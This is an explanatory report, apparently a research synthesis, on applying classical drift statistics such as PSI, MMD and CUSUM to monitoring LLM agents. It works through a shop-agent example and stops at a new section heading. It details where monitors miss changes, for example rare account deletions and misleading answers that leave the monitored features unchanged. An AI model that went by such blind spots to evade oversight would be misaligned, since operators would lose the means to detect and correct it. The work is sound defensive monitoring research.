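# Can drift monitoring methods from classical machine learning detect changes in the behavior of LLM agents?

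## What drift statistics measure and what can change in an agent

Drift is any change over time in a system's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Drift monitoring means checking whether a predictive model still works under the conditions its builders designed it for. Banks and other firms compare a recent sample of the model's data (the current window) with an earlier sample that counts as normal (the reference window), and investigate when a statistic shows that the two have diverged.

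Drift statistics come from credit scoring, factory quality control and research on data streams, and they suit models that turn a row of numbers into one prediction. Firms now also run agents, which are programs that use a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text, to carry out requests by searching databases, calling other software and writing answers. An agent produces free text and a sequence of actions, and some of its parts can change without notice to the firm. How much drift statistics help with agents depends on what each statistic measures and where an agent's behavior can change.

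### Why a model that never changes needs watching

A credit scorecard is a formula, usually a logistic regression, that converts facts about an applicant (income, number of credit cards, recent credit enquiries) into points, and the point total into a probability of default. Default usually means three missed payments in twelve months, according to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023). Analysts fit the formula once, to past customers, and it then stays the same while the customers change.

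The direct way to test a scorecard is to compare its predictions with actual defaults. If a bank takes on 100 customers with an average predicted default probability of 5%, about 5 of them should default within the year. But the bank learns the true count only when the year is over, and it has been using the scorecard to make loans all that time. So in the meantime, banks check whether today's applicants still resemble those in the development sample. If they don't, analysts have a reason to doubt the predictions, but no evidence yet that the predictions are wrong.

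The two are only loosely linked, as examples from du Pisanie and colleagues show. In one, a new lender enters the market and checks the whole population's credit files for a marketing campaign. Everyone gains one credit enquiry, so a scorecard that penalizes enquiries rates everyone as riskier, although nobody's actual risk has changed. In another, two attributes shift with opposite effects on predicted risk, leaving the average prediction unchanged. An analyst who watches only that average wrongly concludes that the population is stable.

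The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the purpose of monitoring more broadly. Monitoring is meant to show whether a model still works as intended after the market, the bank's customers or products, or the usefulness of its data have changed. If the model doesn't, the bank may have to adjust or rebuild it.

### Inputs, outputs and concept drift

Here, x is what the model receives (the applicant's attributes) and y is the correct answer (whether the applicant later defaults). P(x) describes how common each kind of applicant is, P(y) how common default is, and P(y|x) how likely an applicant with attributes x is to default. The joint distribution is P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x).

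A change in the inputs alone alters P(x) but not P(y|x). A bank that starts advertising to students gets younger applicants with lower incomes, but an applicant with given attributes is as likely to default as before. Concept drift alters P(y|x). In a recession, people with the same income and the same number of cards default more often, so the scorecard's probabilities are wrong even if the mix of applicants is the same as last year's.

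A change in the distribution of outputs, P(y), usually comes with other changes. Suppose that 40% of defaulters and 10% of reliable payers have three or more recent credit enquiries, and that these two figures stay the same while the share of defaulters doubles from 5% to 10%. The probability that an applicant with three or more enquiries will default then rises from about 17% to about 31%, so the change in P(y) has also produced concept drift. The share of applicants with that many enquiries rises only from 11.5% to 13%, which gives a monitor that tracks only the inputs very little evidence of the change.

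Terminology varies between authors. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) uses "covariate shift" for changes in inputs, "prior probability shift" for changes in outputs, and "concept shift" for changes in the relation between them. In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2020) apply "concept drift" to any change in P(x, y). The narrow sense, a change in P(y|x), is more useful because that change makes a fixed model wrong.

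The symbol ŷ denotes the model's own prediction. A scorecard is a fixed formula, so the same x always gives the same ŷ, and the distribution of predictions can move only if P(x) moves. A bank that monitors its scores is therefore monitoring its applicants, though it sees only the changes that affect the scores. With an agent, the distribution of ŷ can move even if P(x) stays the same.

### Statistics that compare two samples

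The population stability index (PSI) works on categories, or on numbers that an analyst has sorted into bins:

PSI = Σ (current share − reference share) × ln(current share / reference share)

The sum runs over the bins, and ln is the natural logarithm. No term can be negative, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, found the earliest reference to the index in a 1994 work on credit scoring by Lewis, who coined the name. Lewis's thresholds became customary: below 0.1 the population is close enough to the original, from 0.1 to 0.25 someone should investigate, and above 0.25 the model may need rebuilding. These rules of thumb do not account for sample size.

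The PSI formula has a firmer theoretical basis than the thresholds. *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (Burakov and Sudjianto, 2026) shows that it is identical to the Jeffreys divergence, a measure of the distance between two distributions that statisticians have studied since the 1940s. PSI is therefore zero only when the two sets of shares match exactly, and swapping the reference and current windows does not change the result.

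A shop's customer-service agent might have three tools. In the reference window, 50% of its tool calls look up an order, 30% search the help pages and 20% issue a refund. In the current window, order lookups make up 40% of calls, help-page searches 30% and refunds 30%.

| Tool | Reference share | Current share | Difference | ln(current/reference) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
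| Search the help pages | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue a refund | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.063 |

A PSI of 0.063 is "stable" by the usual rule, even though refunds' share of the agent's calls has grown by half. If each window held 1,000 independent calls, the standard error that Burakov and Sudjianto derive would give a 95% interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.09, so sampling noise would not explain the change. The PSI would reach 0.1 only if about 13 percentage points moved from lookups to refunds, and 0.25 only if the refund share slightly more than doubled.

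PSI is less sensitive to changes in rare actions. Suppose the agent can also delete customer accounts, and deletions rise from 0.1% to 1% of calls while the other tools keep their relative shares. This tenfold increase gives a PSI of about 0.02. PSI on tool shares also doesn't reflect the sequence or content of calls. If an agent began to issue refunds before looking up the order instead of after, it would make the same calls in the same proportions, and the index would be zero. A tool that appears in only one of the two windows makes the index infinite, as du Pisanie and colleagues point out, so analysts need a convention for empty bins. Potgieter and colleagues write the formula so that it skips any bin with no current cases.

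The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs no thresholds from custom. It works on values that have an order, such as incomes or the lengths of answers. For each value v, let F(v) be the share of the sample at or below v. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' curves:

D = max over v of | F_reference(v) − F_current(v) |

If 70% of the reference answers and 55% of the current ones have 200 words or fewer, D is at least 0.15. The analyst computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if nothing had changed, and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level such as 5%.

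With a lot of data, the test detects differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a development sample of 100,000 customers, half of them men, and a later sample of the same size with 50.5% men. The p-value is 0.15%, so the test rejects stability, though hardly any banker would care about the difference. The test also doesn't suit the shop agent's tool calls, because D depends on the order of the categories and tools have no natural order. If the tools' shares went from 50/30/20 to 55/35/10, D would be 0.10 with the tools in that order and 0.05 with the last two swapped.

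Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles items with many dimensions. The analyst chooses a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to a pair of similar items and a low value to a dissimilar pair, and then compares average similarity within the windows with average similarity across them:

MMD² = mean k(r, r′) + mean k(c, c′) − 2 × mean k(r, c)

Here r and r′ are two different items from the reference window, c and c′ are two different items from the current window, and each mean runs over all such pairs. If average similarity is 0.8 both within each window and across the two, MMD² is zero. If similarity across the windows is 0.6 and similarity within each is still 0.8, MMD² is 0.4. A common kernel is the Gaussian one, k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ). *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) uses it with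 σ set to the median distance between points.

To decide whether an MMD value is large, analysts usually run a permutation test. They pool the two windows, randomly split the items into two groups of the original sizes, recompute MMD, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the fraction of random splits that give a value at least as large as the original one. MMD and this test also work on text if each text is first converted into a list of numbers (an embedding). The changes MMD can detect then depend on the kernel and on what information the embedding retains.

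### Statistics that follow a stream

PSI, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and MMD compare two complete batches of data, while other detectors update with every new observation. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) credits the Drift Detection Method (DDM) to Gama and colleagues in 2004, adaptive windowing (ADWIN) to Bifet and Gavaldà in 2007, and the sequential approach behind the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart to Page in 1954.

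DDM follows a model's error rate. After i cases, let p be the share of wrong predictions so far and s = √(p(1 − p)/i) its standard deviation. The method keeps the values p_min and s_min from the point at which p + s was lowest. *From XAI to MLOps* (2024) gives the two alarm levels:

warning when p + s ≥ p_min + 2 × s_min
drift when p + s ≥ p_min + 3 × s_min

In the scheme that Lu and colleagues describe, the system starts training a replacement model at the warning level and switches to it at the drift level. Suppose a model made 50 errors in its first 1,000 cases, and p + s was lowest at that point. Then p_min is 0.05, s_min is about 0.0069, and the drift level is 0.0707. If the model makes 81 errors in the next 1,000 cases, its overall error rate is 6.55%, p + s is 0.0710, and DDM reports drift. DDM takes about a thousand cases to detect this rise from 5% to 8% because it averages over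 all cases since the start.

ADWIN avoids a fixed starting point. It keeps a window of recent values, tries every way of cutting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares the two means:

θ = | mean of older part − mean of newer part |

When θ exceeds a threshold that depends on a chosen confidence parameter, ADWIN reports a change and drops the older part of the window. The window therefore grows while ADWIN detects no change and shrinks when it detects one, so the user does not have to set the length of either part in advance.

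A CUSUM chart accumulates small deviations that would look harmless one at a time. For an upward shift, SAS's *XCHART Statement*, a page of software documentation, gives the rule as

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + z_t − k), with an alarm when S_t > h

The starting value S_0 is zero, z_t is the deviation of period t's average from its target in standard errors, k is an allowance that the rule subtracts each period, and h is the alarm limit. While the process is on target, the subtraction keeps pulling the sum back toward zero. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a lasting shift of one standard error adds about 0.5 per period, and the alarm tends to come after eight or nine periods. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, writes that the chart is mainly used to detect gradual shifts but can also detect sudden ones better than the ordinary Shewhart chart, which judges each point alone. For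 the shop agent, z_t could be calculated from the daily share of refunds, and the chart would detect a slow drift well before any single day looked odd.

### Which tools need correct answers

| Tool | What goes in | Does it need correct answers (labels)? |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | Shares per category or bin, from two windows | No |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test | Ordered values, from two windows | No |
| MMD | Items with a similarity measure, from two windows | No |
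| DDM | A right-or-wrong mark for each case | Yes |
| ADWIN | A stream of numbers | Only if the numbers are errors |
| CUSUM | A stream of numbers | Only if the numbers are errors |

ADWIN and CUSUM accept any sequence of numbers, so they can monitor either a model's error rate or unlabeled input data. Papers therefore classify them differently. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) introduces them among methods that mostly track error rates. *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications* (2025) runs them on unlabeled input data and counts only DDM and a related method as dependent on labels.

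Methods that look only at the inputs need no labels, but they assume that P(x) and P(y|x) tend to change together. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) concludes that they therefore cannot detect concept drift when the inputs stay the same. In the credit enquiry example, the default risk of one group nearly doubled, but the PSI of the enquiry attribute would be only about 0.002.

The assumption sometimes holds well enough, as it does for malware classifiers. Attackers keep rewriting their programs, and correct labels don't arrive promptly. Berruz Chungata and colleagues ran 400 experiments on such classifiers, 240 of which retrained a model only when MMD or one of two other label-free detectors raised an alarm. Accuracy was only slightly lower than with retraining at regular intervals, and far fewer models were retrained. But new malware looks different from old malware, so the change is visible in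 the inputs, whereas a recession can make borrowers more likely to default without changing what their loan applications look like.

*Time to Retrain?* also describes a middle course, semi-supervised detection, in which people label only part of the data. This is often the realistic option for agents. A coding agent's work comes with tests, so DDM could run on the pass or fail results. Nobody knows at the time whether a customer-service agent's answer was right, but a firm can pay people to grade a few hundred answers a week.

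### How an LLM agent works

An LLM agent runs in a loop. The harness, which is the software around the model, combines a system prompt (standing instructions), tool descriptions and the user's request into one text. The model uses this text to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The serving software, which runs the model on its hardware, picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step. When the new text contains a tool call, such as an order lookup, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. The loop usually ends when the model produces an answer for the user. A trace records the messages, tool calls and results of one run.

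Serving software usually picks tokens partly at random, so two runs on the same request can differ. An agent's output is therefore a draw from a distribution P(ŷ|x), whereas a scorecard's output is a fixed function of x. The agent's distribution can also change. A bank can attribute a shift in its scores to a change in its applicants, but a firm whose agent's answers shift cannot tell from the answers alone whether the requests or the agent changed.

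### Where an agent's behavior can change

A provider may replace the model's weights, the numbers set by training, with those of a newer version, sometimes under the same product name. Any behavior can then change at once. The serving software can also change while the weights stay the same. It determines the precision of the arithmetic, how tokens are picked and how messages are formatted for the model, and each of these can alter answers.

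Someone may change the harness by editing the system prompt, adding or removing a tool, rewording a tool's description or changing what the agent's memory keeps. A one-line edit can redirect a large share of the tool calls. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands*, a vendor's commentary on the Federal Reserve guidance, mentions such edits, along with model updates and new kinds of input, as reasons an agent's behavior shifts.

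An agent's user requests correspond to the bank's applicants. They change with the seasons, product launches and users' growing familiarity with the system. Retrieved data is whatever the agent's tools return, such as help pages, database rows and search results. If the shop rewrites its refund policy page, the agent may issue more refunds even though the model, prompt and questions are the same. The shop may want this change, but a drift statistic does not show whether a change is wanted.

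Unlike a scorecard, an LLM agent accumulates context during a session. Each answer and tool result is added to the text the model uses to produce its next step, so an early mistake can affect every later step, and the agent may behave differently at step 60 than at step 2. If sessions get longer on average, the agent's overall statistics can change even though it would respond to any given text as before.

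How much of this an operator can see depends mainly on whether they run the model themselves or rent access to it through an endpoint, the address where a provider serves the model.

| What can change | What the operator can see |
|---|---|
| Model weights | Everything if it runs the model itself. If it rents the model, only a name or version label and the provider's announcements |
| Serving software | Everything if it runs the model itself. Otherwise very little |
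| Harness | Everything if it built the harness. In a finished product that it bought, only some settings |
| Users' requests | The full text, within the limits of privacy rules |
| Retrieved data | What the agent fetched, if the traces record it, but not always what changed at the source |
| Accumulated context | The whole session, if the traces keep it |

An operator that rents its model therefore knows most about the inputs, which classical monitoring already covers, and least about the weights and the serving software. The weights, the serving software, or a harness that someone else maintains can change without users being told (an undisclosed update).

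*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* observes that research on drift detectors assumes an alarm leads to retraining. An operator that rents its model usually cannot retrain it at will, but can edit the prompt, return to an older version if the provider still offers one, or move to another model.

US bank guidance reflects the difference. A footnote in the Federal Reserve guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", though the Fed still expects a bank's general risk management to cover them. In November 2026 another bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, issued a framework for its examiners that covers such systems under the name "Super Intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework sets no enforceable requirements. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), reports that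 banks may adapt their checks to non-determinism and to "third-party or continuously updated models", and that monitoring may address both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. The account deletions with a PSI of 0.02 would be an example of such rare events.

An operator can still narrow down the cause of a change by holding x constant, which means repeatedly sending the same probe prompts in fresh sessions, with no live data for the agent to retrieve. This rules out new requests, new documents and long sessions as causes. If a difference in the answers lasts and exceeds the random variation between runs, it must come from the weights, the serving software or the harness. This method misses changes that affect only requests unlike the probes.

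## Theory: what the statistics assume and where free text breaks the assumptions

Drift statistics suit credit data well because the data are numerical, applicants mostly behave independently of one another, and the outcomes eventually become known. An agent's traces don't meet any of these conditions well. Statistical methods can fix some of the resulting problems, but solving others depends on whether someone guessed in advance what might change.

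### Text has to become features

PSI needs categories and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs ordered values. Free text has neither, so the operator must first extract features, such as the length of an answer, whether it is a refusal, which tools the agent called, or a quality score from a second model. The choice of features matters more than the choice between PSI and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that LLMs recommend, reports that the standard in commercial monitoring tools is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous metrics and PSI for discrete ones.

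If the shop's agent starts telling customers that they have 60 days to return a product when the policy allows 30, but answer length, tone and tool calls stay the same, tests on those features will miss the change however much data the operator collects. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying LLM systems safely, acknowledges this limit in its own drift statistic. The statistic is the share of requests for which two successive versions of a system choose different types of outcome (answer, abstain, escalate or authorize an action). Replacing a right answer with a wrong one doesn't change the outcome type, so the framework pairs the statistic with task-specific scoring of correctness. Coarse bins can also hide changes. If the only bins for answer length are "under 200 words" and "200 or more", a fall from 190 words to 50 leaves PSI at zero.

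Adding features to a drift measure lets it detect more kinds of shift but makes it less sensitive to each. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes this trade-off, noting that a narrow measure reacts quickly to the shift its designers expected but may miss all others. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024), which studies whether a provider serves the model it advertises, describes the same trade-off in the choice of kernel for maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). If the kernel uses only whether an answer passes an automatic check, MMD is zero for any two models that pass equally often, however differently they write. With a "universal" kernel, MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but the test may need far more samples than are available.

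### Exact answers rarely repeat

If an operator avoids choosing features by treating every distinct answer as its own category, two windows may have no answer in common. Gao and colleagues give 128,256 tokens as the vocabulary size of Llama-3, a family of models from Meta, and 250 tokens as a common answer length, so the number of possible answers has more than 1,270 digits. Nearly all of these answers have negligible probability, but enough plausible ones remain that the windows may not overlap.

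The counts are then all ones and zeros, and PSI is infinite because every answer is missing from one window or the other. *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (Ba, 2026) recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence when some categories are small, since it stays finite when a category is empty. That helps when the categories are tools and the agent seldom calls one of them. But when the windows share no answers, this divergence takes its maximum value, ln 2, whether or not the model has changed.

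MMD has the same weakness when its kernel gives 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise, because it then depends on exact matches. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, tests that count exact answers lost power quickly as answers grew from 1 token to 50, while tests using a kernel that gives partial credit for matching tokens lost much less. The other solution is to ask questions with very short answers, so that identical answers are common.

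### Correct answers arrive late or never

Error-rate detectors such as DDM need each answer labeled right or wrong, but most of the shop agent's answers will never be labeled. Customers complain about some wrong answers but don't notice others, and the complaint rate also depends on how easy it is to complain.

A second LLM can grade every answer, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines many model-made labels with a few human ones. In general, the human labels are used to correct the model's bias. Suppose the grading model marks 6% of 5,000 answers as wrong. People check 200 of these answers and find 9% wrong, where the model had marked only 5%. Adding the difference of 4 percentage points gives a corrected estimate of 10%. In the paper's question-answering experiments, the false-alarm rate stayed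 below its 15% target throughout, and more accurate grading models gave tighter bounds on the error rate. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) also uses the grading model to choose which prompts people should label, so that a developer can decide sooner whether an update made a model better, worse or neither.

These methods need fewer human labels, but they still need some. An operator with no labels can use only the statistics that don't require them, and those have another problem with live traffic.

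### Changed requests look like changed behavior

The distribution of an agent's outputs mixes the requests with the agent's responses to them:

P(ŷ) = Σ P(x) × P(ŷ|x), summed over all requests x

Suppose 20% of the shop's requests are complaints about damaged goods. The agent issues a refund in 60% of complaints and in 5% of other requests, so 16% of all requests end in a refund. After a week of bad deliveries, complaints make up 40% of requests, and the refund share rises to 27% although the agent responds to each kind of request exactly as before. Now suppose that at the same time an update halves the agent's refund rate for complaints, to 30%. The overall share is then 15%, close to the original 16%, so a monitor that tracks only this share is unlikely to detect the large change in the agent's behavior.

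If the operator can sort requests into types, it can compare the agent's behavior within each type. The refund rate for complaints fell from 60% to 30%, and applying the new rates to the old mix of requests gives an overall refund share of 10% instead of 16%. The accuracy of this comparison depends on how well the requests are sorted. If complaints also shifted from cheap goods to expensive ones, and the agent handles those differently, the comparison still partly confuses a change in the requests with a change in the agent.

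Requests can also change because the agent's behavior changed, so drift in the inputs does not rule out drift in the agent. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that statisticians should treat LLM interactions as one dependent process, in which earlier responses influence later prompts. If the agent's answers become vaguer, customers will send more follow-up questions, and an analyst may mistakenly attribute the drift to the customers.

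Probe prompts avoid these problems because the operator chooses P(x) and keeps it constant. Gao and colleagues count the similarity of two answers only if both respond to the same prompt. MMD is then an average over prompts of the distance between the old and new answers, so a difference in the mix of requests cannot contribute to it.

### How large PSI gets when nothing has changed

Even with good features and a constant mix of requests, two windows will differ by chance. Let the reference window contain n items and the current window m items, each sorted into the same B bins. Suppose both windows come from the same distribution, in which bin b has true share p_b, and let r_b and c_b be the observed reference and current shares.

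When both observed shares are close to p_b, ln(c_b / r_b) is approximately (c_b − r_b) / p_b. Substituting this into the PSI formula gives

PSI ≈ Σ (c_b − r_b)² / p_b

The difference c_b − r_b has mean zero and variance p_b(1 − p_b)(1/n + 1/m). Each term of the sum is therefore (1 − p_b)(1/n + 1/m) on average. The shares add up to 1, so the B terms add up to

average PSI ≈ (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m)

The full distribution follows from the same approximation. Apart from the factor (1/n + 1/m), the sum is essentially Pearson's classical statistic for comparing two sets of counts, which has a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom:

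PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × χ²(B − 1)

Ba credits this result to Yurdakul and Naranjo. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, had observed that firms apply the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds without reference to error rates. With ten bins, the formula gives:

| Items in each window | Average PSI with no change | Level exceeded in 5% of comparisons | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.1 |
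|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.338 | 83% |
| 200 | 0.09 | 0.169 | 35% |
| 500 | 0.036 | 0.068 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.034 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 | practically zero |

With 200 items per window, PSI would exceed 0.1, the threshold for investigation, in about a third of comparisons even if nothing had changed. With 10,000 items, that threshold is about thirty times the value PSI would exceed by chance in 5% of comparisons, so PSI could rise far beyond anything chance would produce and still count as "stable". Simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, who treat the reference shares as known exactly, show the same problem at the upper threshold of 0.25. With ten categories and 50 customers, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples although nothing had changed. With 500 customers and a real shift equal to a PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in 0.03% of samples.

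The approximation is accurate when each bin holds enough items. Ba simulated 10,000 pairs of windows with five categories and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. The actual rate was 5.1% with 500 items per window and 5.8% with 100. The usual advice is that the expected count in every bin should be at least five.

A more common mistake is to use the wrong factor. The correct factor is (1/n + 1/m) when the reference shares are estimated from a sample, and 1/m when they are known exactly. In Ba's simulations, using 1/m for two equal-sized samples raised the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes the opposite mistake. It uses PSI to check that the online marketplace eBay spreads visitors evenly over 100 buckets. The correct share is exactly 1%, but the formula treats it as an estimate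 from a second sample, which in one version doubles the alarm level. That version raised no false alarms in 306 real cases, against 31 for Pearson's test, and the doubling probably explains most of the difference. Even small imbalances still exceed the doubled level at eBay because its samples run from half a million to several billion.

Agents' traces also violate the formula's assumption that items are independent, because tool calls from the same session resemble each other. For example, a customer with a damaged parcel may trigger three order lookups and a refund. Suppose each window of 200 calls comes from 20 sessions of ten calls, with a correlation of 0.3 between calls in the same session. The variance of each tool's share is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent calls. The average PSI when behavior has not changed rises from 0.09 to about 0.33, which is above even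 the "rebuild the model" threshold. The operator can avoid these false alarms by counting one value per session, or by running a permutation test that shuffles whole sessions instead of single calls.

### Rare behavior

Averages over many categories are a poor way to monitor rare, serious actions. The tenfold rise in account deletions, from 0.1% to 1% of runs, adds only (0.010 − 0.001) × ln(0.010 / 0.001) = 0.0207 to PSI, and the small fall in the share of other runs brings the total to about 0.021. The usual threshold for investigating is 0.1, about five times higher. Deletions would have to reach about 3% of runs, thirty times the old rate, for PSI to reach 0.1, and about 6% for it to pass 0.25.

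Testing the deletion rate directly works much better. In a window of 1,000 independent runs, the operator should expect one deletion at the old rate and ten at the new one. If five or more deletions trigger an alarm, the binomial distribution implies false alarms in about 0.4% of windows before the change and detection in about 97% of windows after it. These figures assume that the operator knows the old rate from a long history.

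The missed change is due more to the 0.1 threshold and the other categories than to the index itself. With two categories (deletion or no deletion) and 1,000 runs per window, the chi-square formula gives a 5% critical value of 0.0077, which 0.021 clearly exceeds. With ten categories the critical value rises to 0.034, which the deletions can reach only if noise in the other categories adds to the index. An exact binomial test is still safer, since one expected deletion is too few for the chi-square approximation.

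An operator can count only the behaviors it has thought of. Deletions are easy to count because each one is a tool call, but many harmful behaviors, such as misleading a customer, appear only in the text, and the operator needs a classifier to find them. Suppose the classifier flags every harmful run but also 1% of harmless ones. When the share of harmful runs rises from 0.1% to 1%, the share of flagged runs rises only from 1.1% to 2.0%. To keep false alarms roughly as rare as before, the operator has to wait for 21 flags in 1,000 runs, and the chance of detecting the change drops from 97% to a little over 40%.

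### Many features, every day

Each additional feature an operator monitors, such as a tool's share of calls, answer length, refusals, deletions or the grader's score, adds false alarms. If the operator tests 20 independent features daily, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm per day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The expected total is about 30 false alarms a month.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 columns and no drift. The population stability index (PSI), with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day brought 50 rows, on 29 days at 100 rows, on about 12 at 150 and on fewer than two at 200. Theory predicts the result at 50 rows if an alarm on any column counts, because each column exceeds 0.2 about 35% of the time when compared with a large reference sample.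 At 100 rows, the same approximation predicts only about 7 days with alarms, probably because some columns have nearly empty bins, where the approximation is poor.

The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, limits the chance of any false alarm by dividing the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With a 5% rate and 20 features, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. The analyst sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most (k/K) × 0.05, and raises alarms for the first k features. If the smallest of the 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007, Benjamini–Hochberg flags all three features, while Bonferroni flags only the first.

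Both make real changes harder to detect. Singh writes in the summary that the Bonferroni correction substantially reduced false alarms in the simulations, but the detailed counts are identical with and without it, so they provide little evidence of the benefit.

Neither correction accounts for repeated testing over time when applied to one day's features. A single feature tested at the 5% level on a fresh batch every day has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days. Reusing one reference window makes alarms cluster, because an unusual reference will differ from every later batch. The chance of a false alarm also rises when an analyst keeps adding data to a test and stops at the first significant result, as *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* points out.

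Anytime-valid tests keep the false-alarm probability below the chosen level no matter when the analyst stops. Many of them work like a series of bets. The analyst starts with an imaginary wealth of 1, bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed at each observation, and raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The bets must be fair, meaning that wealth cannot grow on average if nothing has changed.

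Suppose refunds normally make up 20% of the shop agent's tool calls. The analyst multiplies the wealth by 1.5 after each refund and by 0.875 after any other call. At a 20% refund share, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the bet is fair. The probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%, so the analyst can check after every call without raising the false alarm probability above that limit. If refunds rise to 30%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by about 0.028 per call, and the alarm comes after a little over 100 calls. But these multipliers suit a rise to 30%, and the wealth would shrink if refunds fell.

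Zhou and colleagues adapt the bet as data arrive to whatever appears to have shifted, which eases the trade-off between narrow and broad measures. Their method in effect starts a new bet at every observation, since a change could begin at any time. The alarm level sets an approximate lower bound on the average number of observations before a false alarm, so a level of 1,000 gives at least about 1,000 observations. The bound is approximate because the monitor has to estimate normal behavior from a calibration sample, though 30 items were enough in their experiments. On three real streams of text or images, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes, the adaptive monitors detected shifts faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level. The theory still assumes independent observations, so whole sessions are a better unit to monitor than single calls.

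eBay offers some evidence from practice. Its first check on whether experiments had the right ratio of users in each group was a t-test, which Nie and colleagues describe as overly sensitive and noisy. They replaced it with sequential tests, which they report produce far fewer false alarms while keeping the sensitivity they need across hundreds of experiments a day.

### An unchanged model still varies

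All of these tests compare a difference with normal variation, which for an LLM includes variation between runs of the same prompt. Some of this variation is deliberate, because a setting called temperature controls how randomly the serving software picks tokens. At temperature 0, the software always picks the most probable token, which should make the answers identical.

Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) relays an explanation from the company Thinking Machines Lab of why this affects users. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the arithmetic. Even if the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, users can't control which other requests arrive at the same moment, so the same request can produce different results.

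The size of the rounding effect depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much the probability of the top token varied in four models on math and coding problems. In tests on two and four processors, the variation was about 4.5 to 11 times as large with the BF16 format as with FP16, which stores more digits. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the variation is significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. Rounding therefore matters most where the model has two or more plausible ways to continue, and once one token differs, the rest of the answer can diverge.

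Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, measured the combined effect on whole answers. Nicholson sent each prompt 20 or 30 times to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model behind an API, and to llama3.1-8b, which ran locally. The study recorded the number of distinct answers divided by the number of runs, and the average word overlap between pairs of answers (1 means the same set of words).

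| Model | Temperature | Distinct answers per run | Average word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 0 | 0.24 | 0.89 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| gpt-4o-mini | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| llama3.1-8b | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

A value of 0.24 corresponds to about seven different answers in 30 runs. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new answer, and two answers shared only about half their words. Small changes to the prompt, such as synonyms, raised the figure for gpt-4o-mini at temperature 0 from 0.24 to 0.57. Nicholson calls this variation "baseline behavioural drift", but it isn't a change over time. The study covers two small models and measures only wording, not how often the meaning of an answer varied. Still, it shows that a different answer to the same prompt is very weak evidence that a model has changed.

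An operator needs several runs of each probe prompt in both windows to compare the difference between windows with the differences within them. It should also spread the runs over the day. If batches are larger at busy hours, a reference window from the night and a current window from the afternoon could differ slightly even though nobody has changed anything.

### A detectable change and a harmful one

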